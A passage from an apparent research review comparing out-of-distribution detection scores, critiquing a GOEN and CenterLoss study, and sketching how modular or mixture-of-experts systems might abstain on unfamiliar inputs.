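| Nearest neighbours | 84.9% | 85.0% | 99.1% | 89.7% |
| ODIN | 85.6% | 84.7% | 95.8% | 88.7% |
| Ensemble of five networks | 87.8% | 87.7% | 89.3% | 88.3% |
| Energy | 85.5% | 83.8% | 94.8% | 88.0% |
| EpiNet | 84.7% | 87.8% | 90.0% | 87.5% |
| Repeated passes with dropout | 83.9% | 87.5% | 90.5% | 87.3% |
| Highest class probability | 82.7% | 85.9% | 91.4% | 86.7% |
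| Evidential learning | 79.5% | 84.3% | 93.7% | 85.8% |
| Largest routing weight | 64.4% | 72.1% | 74.9% | 70.5% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 57.5% | 60.7% | 85.6% | 67.9% |

The routing weights did about 16 points worse on average than the simplest score, the highest class probability. Even when the novel images were pure noise, the routing weights scored the familiar image as more novel in a quarter of comparisons. This result counts against routing weights as a novelty score, but not necessarily against mixtures of experts, because Ray did not report how well the mixture's own class probabilities detected novel images.

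Smaller differences in the table are weaker evidence. Ray ran the baselines with a single set of random seeds, and the networks' accuracy on familiar photographs ranged from 82.0% for evidential learning to 95.3% for the ensemble. Some of the differences in detection may therefore come from how well each network happened to train.

GOEN rescales activations from two depths of the network to a standard length, then measures Mahalanobis distance on them. A small extra network combines this distance with two other signals. Ray trained the extra network on random noise and on house-number photographs separate from those in the test, which gave GOEN an advantage over the other scores on those two kinds of image. GOEN also had the best result on the new objects, which are a fairer test.

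Training on examples of house numbers may not have mattered much. A version of GOEN trained with noise alone had an AUROC of 92.2% on house numbers, compared with 91.6% for the same version trained with house numbers included. Ray's text describes a drop to 89.1%, but in the results that figure is for the new objects.

The paper's title refers to the finding that removing CenterLoss, a training penalty that pulls the activations of each class closer together, raised GOEN's average AUROC from 93.7% to 94.8%. Ray suggests that very tight clusters distort the distances the detector relies on. However, the comparison used only one seed, and when Ray repeated the version with CenterLoss on five seeds, its average ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, so the gain could be due to chance. Using activations from only one depth lowered the average by about one point, which could also be due to chance.

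### What a cautious design would need

To abstain, a router would need an option to choose no expert. Suppose developers add this option with a fixed logit of 2. For router logits of (−6, −10, −10, −10), the option gets more than 99.9% of the weight, so the system abstains. For (4, 0, 0, 0), the option gets only 11%. It catches inputs that match every expert poorly but misses a strange input that matches one expert well. Developers could train the router to choose "no expert" on examples of unfamiliar inputs, but like outlier exposure, this might not work on inputs unlike the examples.

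The system would therefore also need a separate estimate of how familiar the input is to each module. This estimate could override the router when the chosen module was trained on nothing similar. For the three modules with harm estimates of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.60, a cautious rule might abstain if the request is unfamiliar to all of them, and otherwise use the highest harm estimate from the modules to which it is familiar. If the request is familiar to the first or second module but not the third, this rule discards the 0.60 estimate and the system answers. Including that estimate would be safer, but it would bring back the false alarms from modules applied outside their subject.

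None of these five studies tests such a design. The routers always choose at least one expert, no module has its own estimate of familiarity, and the systems combine the experts' outputs by weighted sums or averages. TESSERA widens its range when experts are uncertain, which would support a pessimistic decision, but it still has to make a prediction for every molecule.

Feng and colleagues combined six specialised guard models under a pessimistic rule, in which any one of them could flag a conversation. On average, the six caught 47.0% of the failures that none of them had trained on, while a single model trained on all six sets caught 51.8%. The six models shared a pretrained model and most of their training data, so more independent modules might do better. But the result suggests that dividing the data among specialists can reduce detection by more than a pessimistic rule improves it.

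Modules may also be unnecessary for recognising an uncovered input. Developers of a single network can group its training data by domain and measure how far a new input lies from each group, as detectors based on Mahalanobis distance already do with classes. A fair test of a modular design would compare it with a single network that has this kind of detector and the same training data. Modules trained separately might still have an advantage if they kept details that joint training discards, or if developers could add a module for a new domain without affecting the others.
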